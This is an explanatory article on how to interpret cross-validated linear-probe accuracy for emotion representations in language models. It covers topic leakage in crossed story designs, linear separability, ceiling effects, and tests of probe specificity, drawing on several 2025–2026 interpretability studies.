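# Perfect probe accuracy on stories that share situations: what it shows, and what holding out whole situations tests instead

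## What does a cross-validated probe score on stories measure?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the internal numbers of a language model to find out whether those numbers carry some property of a text, such as its sentiment or its main character's emotion. The usual evidence is a score, the share of texts outside the training set that the probe labels correctly. When the probe is trained to label emotions in short stories, the score can be very high, even 100%. The meaning of this score depends a lot on which stories the experimenter kept out of training and how much they have in common with the stories left in.

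### From a story to a point in space

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each token. This vector is called the token's activation. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, used Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google with 46 layers and 4,608 numbers in each activation.

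A story of three hundred tokens yields three hundred vectors at a single layer, but a probe takes only one as input. Researchers usually choose a layer and average the vectors over the tokens. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) averages over all the tokens of the text itself. Hollowell starts at the fiftieth token, by which point the story's emotion should be clear. Each story is then one point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and training the probe means finding a flat boundary between, say, the grief stories and the fear stories.

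### Two ways to draw the boundary

Every linear probe scores a text by a weighted sum of its activation's components:

$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, and $b$ is a constant. A positive score means grief, and a negative score means fear. The two usual probes compute $w$ differently.

Logistic regression turns the score into a probability:

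$$P(\text{grief} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

A score of 0 gives a probability of one half, and a score of 3 gives about 0.95. Training searches for the $w$ and $b$ that make the labels of the training stories as probable as possible. With thousands of weights and a few hundred stories, many choices of $w$ may fit those labels without error, so practitioners usually add a penalty on large weights. Khan and colleagues do this and choose its strength using separate validation data.

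The difference of class means involves no search at all:

$$w = \mu_{\text{grief}} - \mu_{\text{fear}}$$

where $\mu_{\text{grief}}$ is the average activation of the grief stories in the training set, and $\mu_{\text{fear}}$ that of the fear stories. The result points from the middle of one cloud of stories to the middle of the other. To score a new text, one measures how far along that direction it lies, which is $x \cdot w / \lVert w \rVert$. A label needs a cut-off as well, and the natural place for it is halfway between the two means.

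With more than two emotions, researchers compare each emotion's mean with the rest and often call the result an emotion vector. Khan and colleagues use eight emotions and subtract the average of the other seven means from each emotion's mean. Hollowell uses 171 and subtracts the mean over all of them. With $K$ equally represented emotions, both methods give vectors in the same direction, but subtracting the overall mean makes them $(K-1)/K$ times as long.

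The more important practical difference is how much a quirk of a few stories affects each probe. The difference of means depends only on the class averages, so such a quirk changes it only a little. Logistic regression can use any combination of numbers that separates the training stories, including combinations that help with only some of them. This makes it the stronger classifier, but also more likely to learn quirks of the training stories.

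### Accuracy, AUC and folds

Accuracy is the share of texts that get the right label, so it depends on the cut-off. The AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC) is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, which doesn't depend on the cut-off. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose three grief stories score 5, 3 and 2, and three fear stories score 4, 1 and 0. The grief story scores higher in seven of the nine possible grief-fear pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. With the cut-off at 2.5, four of the six stories get the right label, so accuracy is 67%. A probe could even have an AUC of 1 and an accuracy of 50% on these six stories, if every grief story scored above every fear story but the cut-off was below all the scores.

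Neither number is very useful when measured on the stories the probe trained on. *Cross-validation*, a page in the manual for the Python library scikit-learn, explains that a model that merely repeated the labels it had seen would score perfectly on that data but predict nothing useful about new data. The standard solution is k-fold cross-validation.

1. Divide the stories at random into *k* folds of equal size, for example five.
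2. Set one fold aside and fit the probe on the other four. Anything else the experimenter learns from the data, such as how to rescale the activations, has to come from those four folds too.
3. Let the probe label the stories in the fold set aside, and count its mistakes.
4. Repeat until each fold has had its turn as the test fold, then average the results.

In symbols, with $e_i = 1$ if story $i$ gets the wrong label from the probe that did not train on it, and $e_i = 0$ otherwise:

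$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i$$

Five-fold cross-validation trains five different probes and averages their scores, so the result is not the score of any one probe. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved that for ordinary linear regression, the cross-validated error estimates the average error of models that the same method would produce from other training sets drawn from the same population, rather than the error of the model at hand. The score therefore describes the training method more than a particular probe. The usual error bars around it can also be too narrow. In one of the paper's simulations, which used logistic regression on 90 examples with 1,000 features (more features than examples, as is common in probing), intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time.

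The theory assumes that every example is drawn independently from the same population. A random split tends to put features that recur across the collection in both the training and test stories. If the collection covers twenty situations, both sets will cover roughly those twenty. The score then estimates accuracy on new stories about those situations, but not on stories about a twenty-first.

scikit-learn gives the parallel case of medical data with several samples from each patient. Samples from one patient depend on one another, and whoever wants to know how a model does on new patients has to keep whole patients out of the training data. Stories about one situation are like samples from one patient: what a probe picks up from a story about a missed train may help it with another story about the same missed train, an effect known as topic leakage. So the way of splitting is part of the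 claim. "98% on random folds" and "98% on situations absent from training" are different findings, even if the stories and the type of probe are the same.

### How researchers make the stories

Until fairly recently, researchers had to find texts about emotions, but now a language model can write them to specification, as many as the budget allows. The main example is an April 2026 study by Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic summarizes the study in *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026). Hollowell, who repeated much of the study on Gemma, describes the protocol in detail and reprints the topic list and the prompts.

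Sofroniew and colleagues listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and 100 topics, such as a tenant receiving an eviction notice, two coworkers stuck in a lift for three hours, and a neighbour who wants to put up a fence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 stories for every pair of an emotion and a topic, which makes 205,200 stories (171 × 100 × 12). The model's instructions were not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, and to convey the feeling through behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and the circumstances of the scene.

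The same 100 topics therefore recur under every emotion. Each topic appears in 2,052 stories, 12 for each of the 171 emotion words. Statisticians call this a crossed design. In a nested design, each topic occurs with only one emotion, so all the funeral stories might be about grief and all the dark-alley stories about fear. A probe could then get every label right by detecting the topic alone. The crossed design prevents this because each topic occurs equally often with every emotion, so knowing that a story is about an eviction doesn't help predict its emotion.

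Stories that share a topic can still differ in their situations. A joyful story about an eviction notice needs an event that the frightened one lacks, perhaps a better flat or an escape from a bad landlord. The prompt explicitly lets the author convey emotion through circumstances. Each pairing of topic and emotion can therefore have its own events and vocabulary.

Other researchers have used the design with different numbers of stories. Junyuan Hong's blog post *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* describes a full set of 205,200 stories for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a paper on simulated legal testimony, uses five stories for each combination of 23 emotions and 25 topics, or 2,875 in all. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) uses only nine stories for each of the 171 emotions.

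Hollowell read 300 stories from his own set, ten for each of 30 emotions, and judged that 298 clearly depicted the intended emotion and that none broke the word ban. In one failure, the situation implied exasperation, but the character never showed it. In the second, a character meant to be perplexed seemed guilty. Hollowell was the only coder, so we don't know how often a second reader would have agreed. Still, the labels look sound, so they are unlikely to explain anything odd in the scores.

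### What Anthropic did with its stories

The emotion vectors in the Anthropic study are differences of means. By Hollowell's account, Sofroniew and colleagues took activations from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, averaged each story from its fiftieth token, and subtracted the overall mean from each emotion's mean. Then came a cleaning step. They ran emotionally neutral dialogues through the model, found the main directions in which those activations vary (enough of them to cover half the variance), and removed these directions from every emotion vector. van der Ben and colleagues write the removal as

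$$v_e = u_e - \sum_{k=1}^{K} (u_e \cdot p_k)\, p_k$$

where $u_e$ is the vector before cleaning and $p_1, \dots, p_K$ are the neutral directions. This takes out what varies in neutral text. It has no special hold on what varies between an eviction and a garden fence in a story full of feeling.

Anthropic's team also validated the vectors on material other than the stories. They report that, in a large and varied collection of documents, each vector responds most strongly to passages clearly linked to its emotion. Perhaps the neatest test uses prompts in which a user mentions having taken a dose of Tylenol, because only the number changes from prompt to prompt. As the dose rises towards a lethal one, the "afraid" vector becomes more active and the "calm" vector less so. The team also measured the model's preferences among 64 activities, and found that the vectors predicted those preferences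 and that adding a vector to the activations shifted them.

That is a different kind of evidence from a cross-validated accuracy on the stories. Anthropic's summary does not rely on such an accuracy, and it does not support attributing a probe score of 100% to the study. Sofroniew and colleagues also tried a logistic-regression probe for a character's lasting emotional state, but it worked badly. Hollowell reports that the passages in ordinary documents where the probe responded most strongly had little discernible emotional content and that its values there were very low, which the team attributed to overfitting.

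### Three claims that one score invites

A high score on random folds supports the claim that the label can be decoded from the model's activations. A linear rule can distinguish grief from fear using the activation of a new story from the same source. This is a real but modest finding.

A larger claim is that the decoding carries over to situations that no training story was about, as most practical uses require. Anthropic suggests watching emotion vectors for early signs of misbehaviour, and sees an advantage in the fact that a reaction such as desperation can occur in many different settings. A monitor that worked only for a hundred listed topics would be of little use. Results outside the stories are more mixed than results within them. Hong tried 12 short scenarios that imply an emotion without naming it, and the right vector ranked first among 12 candidates in nine of them. Hollowell's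 strictest version of that test recovered none of the 12. He attributes this to large offsets specific to each vector and a poor choice of token to measure at, so the result is weak evidence against the vectors. It does show that a lot can go wrong in moving from a good set of stories to a new piece of text.

A further claim is that the probe responds specifically to grief, and not to sadness, loss or bad news in general. Sofroniew and colleagues concede that their vectors may be "partially confounded by particular details of the settings" that they used to evoke an emotion. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, considers this concession too mild. She argues that any method that starts from human emotion labels will recover whatever goes along with those labels, and so cannot distinguish an emotion from a type of situation that people describe in emotional words.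 She may overstate how little a careful choice of stories can help, but she is right that wide generalisation would not settle her objection, because a probe could work in every situation anyone devised and still be detecting loss rather than grief.

A probe's accuracy doesn't measure whether the model uses the information the probe finds. In two small models, Khan and colleagues could tell positive from negative tweets with about 89% and 91% accuracy using only scores on eight emotion directions. When they removed those directions from the activations, the models' own accuracy fell by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than after a random removal of matched size.

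### A constructed example

A small hypothetical data set can illustrate these claims with numbers. It has two emotions, grief and fear, and 20 situations, with five stories for each combination of emotion and situation.

| Situation | Grief stories | Fear stories | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missed train | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| An eviction notice | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 18 further situations | 90 | 90 | 180 |
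| All 20 situations | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The design is crossed, meaning that each emotion appears in every situation. A nested set of the same size might use ten of the situations only for grief and the other ten only for fear, with ten stories in each situation.

Each story supplies one activation of 4,096 numbers, so the data set is a table with 200 rows and 4,096 columns. Each row also has an emotion label and a note of the story's situation. The probe gets the activation and, in training, the label. It never gets the note, which only the experimenter can use, to decide which stories go into which fold. With five folds, each probe trains on 160 stories and labels the remaining 40. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and each mistake lowers accuracy by half a percentage point. Once all 200 labels are correct, accuracy can't distinguish the probe from a better one (the ceiling effect).

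## Why do probes reach 100%, and what can a perfect score no longer show?

With 200 stories and 4,096 numbers in each activation, a probe is almost guaranteed to score 100% on the stories it trained on, whatever the labels are. Scoring 100% on the stories in the test folds requires a real difference between the classes, but it could be any difference that a weighted sum can pick up.

### Perfect training accuracy comes free

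Suppose we require a probe to score every grief story exactly +1 and every fear story exactly −1. This gives 200 linear equations, one per story, with 4,097 unknowns (the probe's 4,096 weights and a constant). The equations have infinitely many solutions unless the activations happen to satisfy an exact linear relation, as when two stories with different labels have identical activations. A perfect boundary would therefore still exist if we assigned the labels by tossing a coin.

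Linear separability is the existence of a flat boundary that puts every example of each class on its own side. In 1965, the information theorist Thomas Cover counted how many ways of labelling a set of points have this property. He assumed that the points are in general position, meaning no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on up to the dimension of the space. For $N$ points in $d$ dimensions, the number of separable labellings is

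$$C(N,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

out of $2^N$ possible ones. Three points in a plane have 8 labellings, and a straight line can separate all of them. Four points have 16, and a line can separate 14. If the points are the corners of a square, the two failures are the labellings that give diagonally opposite corners the same label.

When $N$ is at most $d+1$, the sum includes every binomial coefficient, so $C(N,d)$ equals $2^N$ and every labelling is separable. The 200 stories can be labelled in about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$ ways, and for each labelling there is a flat boundary in 4,096 dimensions that separates the two classes. The proportion of labellings that are separable only falls to one half at $N = 2(d+1)$, or 8,194 stories here.

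Separability is common in practice too. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six collections of human-written texts at each of 28 layers. They standardized the activations and trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier fitted to leave the widest gap between two classes, with very large penalties for errors. It made no mistakes on its training data in 152 of the 168 combinations of data set and layer. The solver sometimes stopped before it had converged, so they treat the check as a diagnostic rather than a proof. Repeating the check with shuffled labels would show how much of the separability depends on the real labels.

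In the same paper, separability was a poor guide to accuracy on new texts. Common, a data set of general-knowledge claims, was separable in 24 of 28 layers, but the RAPTOR probe (a logistic regression with a tuned penalty) reached only 72–75% accuracy on held-out claims, even at the best layer of each of six models. CounterFact, a set of factual statements, was separable in fewer layers (22 of 28), but held-out accuracy was higher, at 80–91%.

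Separability is another reason to use the usual penalty on large weights. Once a boundary separates the training stories, multiplying $w$ and $b$ by ten leaves every predicted label unchanged but makes the predicted probabilities more extreme, which improves the fit. Without a penalty, the weights grow without limit and logistic regression has no finite solution.

### Perfect test accuracy does not

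Cover's result applies only to the points used to find the boundary. The large number of dimensions therefore doesn't by itself explain a perfect cross-validated score, which is measured on points left out of the fitting.

Shuffling the labels shows the difference between fitting the training stories and predicting the test stories. If we randomly assign "grief" or "fear" to each of the 200 stories separately and rerun five-fold cross-validation, each probe still separates its 160 training stories perfectly. But the test labels are now unrelated to anything the probe could have learned, so it gets about 20 of the 40 test stories right. If we treat the stories as independent, the total accuracy over all five folds should usually be within seven percentage points of 50%, and the chance of getting all 200 right would be about one in $10^{60}$. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) ran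 this kind of control on probes of a code-writing model and got an accuracy of 0.50 with shuffled labels.

A probe with thousands of spare weights can still generalize because its training method favours some of the infinitely many boundaries that fit the training stories. A penalty on large weights favours boundaries that use big, consistent differences between the classes, since these need only small weights. The difference of means finds such differences directly. If grief stories and fear stories differ consistently in some respect, the boundary will tend to follow that difference, which helps the probe classify the test stories correctly.

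A held-out score of 100% is therefore good evidence that some difference the probe can detect goes with the label, but it doesn't identify that difference. It could be the emotion, sentence length, a habit of the model that wrote the stories, or the particular events the model invented for each emotion. Near 100%, a weaker cue need not produce a lower score.

### Why the score stops responding

A simple model makes this precise. Suppose the probe's scores for grief stories follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), and those for fear stories follow another with the same spread. Let $\Delta$ be the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. With the cut-off halfway between them, the probe mislabels a story only if its score strays more than $\Delta/2$ standard deviations towards the other class. Accuracy is therefore

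$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi(\Delta/2)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $z$. The table shows what this means for 200 test stories, again treating them as independent.

| $\Delta$ | Accuracy | Expected mistakes in 200 | Chance of a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84.1% | 32 | practically 0 |
| 4 | 97.7% | 4.6 | 1% |
| 5 | 99.4% | 1.2 | 29% |
| 6 | 99.87% | 0.27 | 76% |
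| 8 | 99.997% | 0.006 | 99.4% |
| 12 | practically 100% | practically 0 | practically 100% |

Raising $\Delta$ from 2 to 4 removes about 27 mistakes, but raising it from 6 to 12 removes only about a quarter of a mistake on average. Because of this ceiling effect, a perfect score is only 1.3 times as likely at $\Delta = 12$ as at $\Delta = 6$, so it is almost no help in deciding which is true. At $\Delta = 6$, the probe makes about one mistake per 740 stories, and we would need about 2,200 test stories for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

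What 200 correct labels do support is a lower bound. With no mistakes in 200 independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 1.5%, which corresponds to a $\Delta$ of at least 4.3. Any larger value fits the result equally well or better. (The limit is looser when situations are the units.)

The AUC doesn't help, because in the same model it equals $\Phi(\Delta/\sqrt{2})$ and approaches its maximum even sooner than accuracy does. At $\Delta = 6$ it is 0.99999, so we would expect about 0.1 wrongly ordered pairs among the 10,000 possible pairs of a grief story and a fear story.

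The ceiling matters most when several cues correlate with the label. Suppose the emotion itself separates the stories with $\Delta = 6$, and so does an unrelated habit of the author model, such as setting grief stories in the evening. If the two cues vary independently within each class, a probe that weights them well reaches $\Delta = \sqrt{6^2 + 6^2} \approx 8.5$. Probes that use only the emotion, only the time of day, or both will usually all score 100% on 200 stories. An experimenter who removed one cue would probably see no change in accuracy, and might wrongly conclude that the cue had never mattered.

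Real scores may not follow bell curves, and a few unusual stories can cause more mistakes than the formula predicts. But the ceiling effect doesn't depend on the shape of the curve.

### Saturation in practice

Wilam provides the clearest measurements, though they concern code rather than emotions. He tested whether a probe on OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model trained mainly to write code, could tell when a piece of Python was doing its usual job. For the word "for", one set of prompts contained real loops, and the other contained the same word in a comment, a string, a variable name or a different grammatical role. In each of two independent draws, each set had 720 prompts, with 90 for each of eight structural patterns. The folds kept each pattern whole, so the probe was always tested on patterns absent from its training data.

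With random weights in the model, median probe accuracy over 164 Python constructs was 0.653, and no construct reached 0.99. At the first trained checkpoint, after about 4 billion tokens, the median was already 0.998. It was 0.999 after 84 billion tokens and still 0.999 after 2 trillion, so accuracy barely changed during almost all of the model's training. At every trained checkpoint examined, at least 145 of the 164 constructs scored 0.99 or more.

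Wilam's probes reached the ceiling even with whole groups held out, so a ceiling score on the emotion stories is not in itself a sign of topic leakage, and a better split may not lower it. The untrained model scored 0.653, well above 0.5, although it had learned nothing about Python, so the arrangement of the prompts and the architecture must account for that score. Some of the signal available to the probe in the trained model could come from the same source.

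*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, by Reblitz-Richardson (2026), instead follows a general language model, OLMo-2 1B, which is open and has 16 layers. The study used 37 checkpoints saved every 1,000 steps at the start of training. It tested whether a separate probe at each layer could identify the morally loaded sentence in each of 240 pairs of short sentences that differed in one word, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Mean accuracy reached about 95% by step 4,000 and stayed roughly flat through the last checkpoint, at step 36,000.

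This plateau is below 100%, so the Gaussian calculation alone does not explain it. A probe at 95% still makes mistakes that a real improvement could reduce. Perhaps some of the pairs are ambiguous, or the probes overfit their small training set. For someone comparing checkpoints, the result is much the same as at 100%, because the score hardly changes.

Bianco and Shiller (2026) come closest to emotion in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*. They had Gemma-2-9B-it, a Google chat model, play a game in which it picks a number from 1 to 3 and receives that many points. They added to the prompt that one choice would bring pain or, in other versions, pleasure, with the intensity given as a number or in words such as "mild". They then trained probes on the activation of the prompt's last token to distinguish pain prompts from pleasure prompts, and the probes reached an AUC of 1.00 from the first layers.

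That result is much weaker than it looks. Bianco and Shiller fitted and scored the probes on the same prompts, and they say they make no claim about held-out data. Ten numerical and eight verbal intensities for each feeling give only 36 distinct prompts, and by Cover's result, so few points are separable under practically any labels. The prompts also contain the words "pain" and "pleasure". The first layer's attention step is the earliest point where the last token's vector can receive anything from those words. Its output already separated the prompts perfectly, which attention could achieve just by carrying the word forward.

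Bianco and Shiller compared the probes with a classifier that used only word counts, which reached an AUC of 0.741 after they corrected for a reversed direction. They interpret this as a substantial lexical signal, but a weaker one than the signal in the activations. The figure is puzzling, because in the prompts as printed, counting the word "pain" would be enough to classify every one correctly. I would therefore be wary of treating the gap between 0.741 and 1.00 as evidence that the activations contain something beyond the words.

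### What can still vary at the ceiling

Several other measurements keep changing after accuracy reaches 100%. They measure how strongly some difference correlates with the label, or how easily a probe finds it. None of them shows what that difference is, so they can supplement a better choice of stories but not replace it.

The most direct option is to measure how far the stories are from the boundary instead of counting mistakes. A story's **margin** is this distance, positive if the story is labeled correctly. Dividing the distance between the class averages by the spread of the scores estimates $\Delta$. With 100 stories in each class, the standard error is about 0.3 when $\Delta$ is 6 and about 0.6 when it is 12. So 200 stories are easily enough to tell these two values apart by margin, though not by counting mistakes, provided that the scores come from held-out stories.

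In Wilam's study, the median margin was 13.8 at the first trained checkpoint, 16.5 after 84 billion tokens and 14.8 at the end, while accuracy barely changed. These numbers should be interpreted carefully because a margin depends on the scale of the activations and on the penalty used in training. Unless the margin is divided by the length of $w$, a weaker penalty alone can make it look larger. Wilam's own objection is that the margin is a single number per construct and doesn't identify the neurons involved.

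He instead compares neurons directly. He subtracts each neuron's average response to the word elsewhere from its average response to the word in its usual role, then lists the 5% of neurons with the largest differences. A probe can distinguish "for" in a loop from "for" in a list comprehension (a compact way to build a list) almost perfectly. The lists of neurons for these two uses overlap by only about a quarter, compared with 5% by chance and 87% for two draws of the same prompts. However, the lists depend heavily on the prompts. Changing the mix of prompt features shifted the underlying measurements more than twice as much as drawing new prompts did.

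**Robustness to noise.** Reblitz-Richardson adds random noise to the test activations and records the smallest amount that pushes a trained probe's accuracy below 60%, called the critical noise. The Gaussian model shows why this can work. If $g$ is the distance between the class averages along the probe's direction, $s$ is the spread of the scores and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise in each component, then

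$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{2\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}}\right)$$

With $s = 1$, accuracy falls to 60% at $\sigma \approx 11.8$ when $g = 6$, and at $\sigma \approx 23.7$ when $g = 12$. Doubling $g$ doubles the noise needed to lower accuracy to 60%, although both probes start at practically 100%.

The calculation also shows two weaknesses. First, the study's standard grid of noise levels stopped at 10, so it would have recorded both of these probes as 10, which is another ceiling. Reblitz-Richardson extended the grid to 100 where many layers reached the limit. Second, by the time accuracy falls to 60%, the added noise is far larger than the natural spread, so the result depends mostly on $g$ in raw units. A layer then looks more robust just because its activations are larger. In OLMo-2 1B, activations grew about eightfold from early to late layers, and the late layers at first seemed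 7 to 15 times as robust. After rescaling, the ratio was only about 2, and most of the apparent change after step 4,000 also disappeared.

Comparisons within one layer of one frozen model avoid this problem, so the measure can be used to compare, say, a grief-versus-fear probe with a grief-versus-joy probe. It can also distinguish probes that have the same accuracy below 100%. When Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned the model on three different collections of text, peak accuracy was 74–75% each time, but mean critical noise was 5.6 after training on bare moral statements and about 7 after the other two. This difference is suggestive rather than conclusive, because fine-tuning can itself change the scale of the activations.

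Another option is to make the task harder until the probe makes mistakes again. Reblitz-Richardson wrote 200 further pairs in which the action stays the same and the context decides its moral value, such as lying to protect a brother versus lying to humiliate him. The single-word contrast became decodable at around step 1,000, and this one at around step 5,000. But a classifier given only word counts still reached 63% on the new pairs, so harder contrasts can also contain easy cues. Harder contrasts don't always lower scores, either. Wilam's comparison of two roles of the same word also saturated. For emotions, the natural choice is a closely related pair such as grief and sadness, which would also help show how specific the probe is.

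Probe scores can also vary more when the probe predicts a degree instead of a category. Bianco and Shiller's probes for numerical intensity explained between 64% and 83% of the variance at the best layer of each part of the network they examined, while their probes separated pain from pleasure perfectly in every part. These scores, too, were measured on the prompts used to fit the probes.

**Fewer training stories.** A strong difference should be easy to find from a handful of examples, so accuracy with very small training sets can reveal what accuracy with large ones hides. Take the difference of class means, with $n$ training stories per class and the same spread of 1 in each of $p$ directions. Errors in the two averages tilt the probe away from the best direction. If the separation along the best direction is $\Delta$, the probe achieves roughly

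$$\Delta' = \frac{\Delta^2}{\sqrt{\Delta^2 + 2p/n}}$$

Suppose $p = 100$. With 80 training stories per class, a $\Delta$ of 6 shrinks only to 5.8, and accuracy is 99.8%. With two per class, it shrinks to 3.1, and accuracy is about 94%, or slightly less because the cut-off is also uncertain. With the same two stories per class, a $\Delta$ of 12 shrinks to 9.2, and accuracy stays at practically 100%. On 200 test stories, the probe would then make about 12 mistakes if $\Delta$ is 6 and none if it is 12.

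Gao and colleagues tested a related prediction for logistic regression, that accuracy should depend mainly on the ratio of training examples to dimensions. They varied the number of training texts in 12 combinations of model, data set and layer, and the median correlation between their formula's predictions and the measured accuracies was 0.90. For each combination, they chose the penalty strength that gave the best agreement, which makes the formula look more accurate than it is.

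With small training sets, the score depends on which few stories the experimenter happens to draw, so it helps to average over many draws. Even then, the learning curve may rise early because the probe has learned a conspicuous word or a stock scene, which may be easier to learn from two stories than grief is.

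## What would show that a probe is specific to one concept?

A grief probe is specific if it responds to grief and not to other things that tend to come with it. Nobody can check all of those, so in practice researchers can only show that a probe is specific relative to the alternatives they name. The obvious alternatives are sadness, fear, general unpleasantness and intensity. A specific grief probe should score low on stories about frightened, disgusted or wildly excited characters who aren't grieving. Sadness is the hardest to separate from grief because grief usually includes it, so the test needs sad stories without grief, such as one about a lonely, aimless Sunday.

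Psychologists have demanded this kind of evidence from their own tests since the 1950s. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, applies their rule to probes: a score may correlate with a related property, but it should not depend on that property among texts with the same target label. A short proof explains why accuracy can't settle the matter. Let $T$ be 1 for grief stories and 0 for others, and let $N$ be 1 for stories with some rival property, such as intensity, and 0 for the rest. Compare two scores:

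$$s_1 = T, \qquad s_2 = T + \alpha N, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1$$

Under $s_2$, every grief story scores at least 1 and every other story at most $\alpha$. Both scores therefore rank every grief story above every other story, so both have an AUC of 1. But if $\alpha$ is 0.9, making a calm story intense raises $s_2$ from 0 to 0.9, close to the minimum of 1 for grief stories. Selectivity, which compares a probe's accuracy on real and arbitrary labels, doesn't address this problem.

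### The contrast set decides what the probe learns

Suppose we train a difference-of-means probe to distinguish the 100 grief stories in the constructed data set from 100 calm stories about the same situations. It scores 100% in cross-validation. We then run it on the 100 fear stories, which we didn't use in training, and it labels 90 of them as grief.

A model with three directions at right angles is enough to produce this result. The directions represent unpleasantness, whatever is peculiar to grief, and whatever is peculiar to fear. Positions are measured in standard deviations of the stories within a class. Calm stories average (0, 0, 0), grief stories (6.5, 4.7, 0) and fear stories (6.5, 0, 4.7). The probe's weights are the grief average minus the calm average, (6.5, 4.7, 0), so unpleasantness affects the score more than the grief direction does. Calm stories score 0 on average and grief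 stories 64.3, so the cut-off is halfway between them, at 32.2. Fear stories average 42.3, all of it from unpleasantness. Scores within a class have a standard deviation of 8.0, so the average fear story is about 1.26 standard deviations above the cut-off, and we expect the probe to label about 90% of fear stories as grief.

Probes trained on other contrasts make different mistakes. The table adds sad stories, which average 6.5 on unpleasantness and 3.4 on the grief direction. It shows how many stories out of 100 each probe is expected to label as grief.

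| Trained on grief against | Grief | Calm | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 100 | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| Fear | 100 | 50 | 0 | 99 |
| Calm and fear, in equal numbers | 100 | 0 | 1 | 98 |

All three probes are nearly perfect on the classes they trained on. Training against fear removes unpleasantness as a cue, but it leaves calm stories exactly on the cut-off, so their labels are random. Training against both fear and calm solves both problems. All three probes still wrongly accept sad stories, because none of the training sets included sadness.

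Klein measured the same effect in two chat models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In one experiment, probes had to tell surgeons from nurses in short biographies, with gender as the rival concept. In the training set, 90% of the surgeons were men and 90% of the nurses were women, roughly as in the original data. Klein trained 70 probes on Qwen with different layers, methods and penalties, and 65 of them came within 0.01 of the best AUC (0.998). Another language model then edited the test biographies, changing only pronouns, gendered nouns and first names. Among those 65 probes, the edits moved the score by 9% to 42% of the average gap between surgeons' and nurses' scores. When gender and occupation were unrelated in the training set, the net effect mostly disappeared.

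Correlations in the training set affect a probe's specificity more than correlations in ordinary writing do. Amazon reviewers refer to themselves about as often in positive reviews as in negative ones. Klein resampled the reviews so that 90% of the negative ones and 10% of the positive ones contained a first-person reference. Adding or removing such a reference then typically moved the sentiment score by 12–17% of the gap between the classes. For negation, which is naturally more common in complaints, the shift was 5–6% under the same training correlation.

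Balanced training data, including the crossed design, does not always make a probe specific to one concept. In restaurant reviews where praise for the food and praise for the service were unrelated in training, rewriting only the food comments still moved Qwen's "service" score by 2–28% of the gap. Changing one kind of praise changes the score for the other because the two point in similar directions in the activations, with a cosine of 0.65–0.83 (1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles).

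### Scoring the rivals

The most direct test is to run the probe on stories about emotions that were absent from its training data. If a grief probe scores high on fear stories, it isn't specific to grief. A low score shows only that the probe doesn't respond to fear, at least as these stories portray it, and it may still respond to other concepts that weren't tested. The new stories should come from the same author model and cover the same situations as the training stories, or they may score low for reasons unrelated to emotion.

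A convincing test also needs to compare the rival concept with both of the concepts the probe was trained to separate. In the constructed example, the grief-against-calm probe ranks fear above calm almost every time, while a probe that ignored fear would do so only half the time. An experimenter who compared fear only with grief would still have a fairly good case for specificity. The probe ranks a random grief story above a random fear story 97% of the time, and moving the cut-off halfway between the grief and fear averages would reduce the share of fear stories labelled as grief from 90% to about 8%.

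Edits such as Klein's are stricter because everything except the rival should stay the same, but they are hard to make. For example, replacing "not good" with "bad" removes a negation but also sharpens the opinion. Two language models checked every edit, and only 41% of the edits to food comments in restaurant reviews were accepted by both. An easier check uses only texts in which the target and the rival disagree, such as biographies of male nurses and female surgeons. Choosing probes by their AUC on these texts reduced the effect of gender edits from 22% to 13% of the gap in Qwen, with almost no loss of accuracy. However, a probe that detected only gender, with the sign reversed, would score perfectly on this check.

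### Every probe on every concept

Researchers can score each probe on every concept. A specific probe should do well on its own concept and be at chance on the others. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, using sentences generated from a grammar and labeled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. The probes they trained on two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, were highly accurate on their own concepts and at chance on the others. Probe quality dropped only when the correlation between two concepts in the training data exceeded about 0.5.

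These four concepts are easy to keep apart, because a sentence in the past tense can have any sentiment. Emotions are harder to separate. In Hollowell's replication, the direction along which the 171 emotion vectors vary most accounts for 26.7% of their variance, and positions along it correlate at 0.72 with human ratings of pleasantness. This was after the cleaning step with neutral dialogues, but there was little reason to expect that step to remove unpleasantness, since neutral dialogues hardly vary in it. We should therefore expect grief probes to respond to many other unpleasant emotions, and a matrix for emotions would be useful for showing which ones and how strongly.

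Because Hollowell subtracts the overall mean, a fear story that scores zero on the grief vector resembles grief as much as the average story in the collection does. It could still score well above a neutral story, and adding a neutral column to the matrix would show whether it does.

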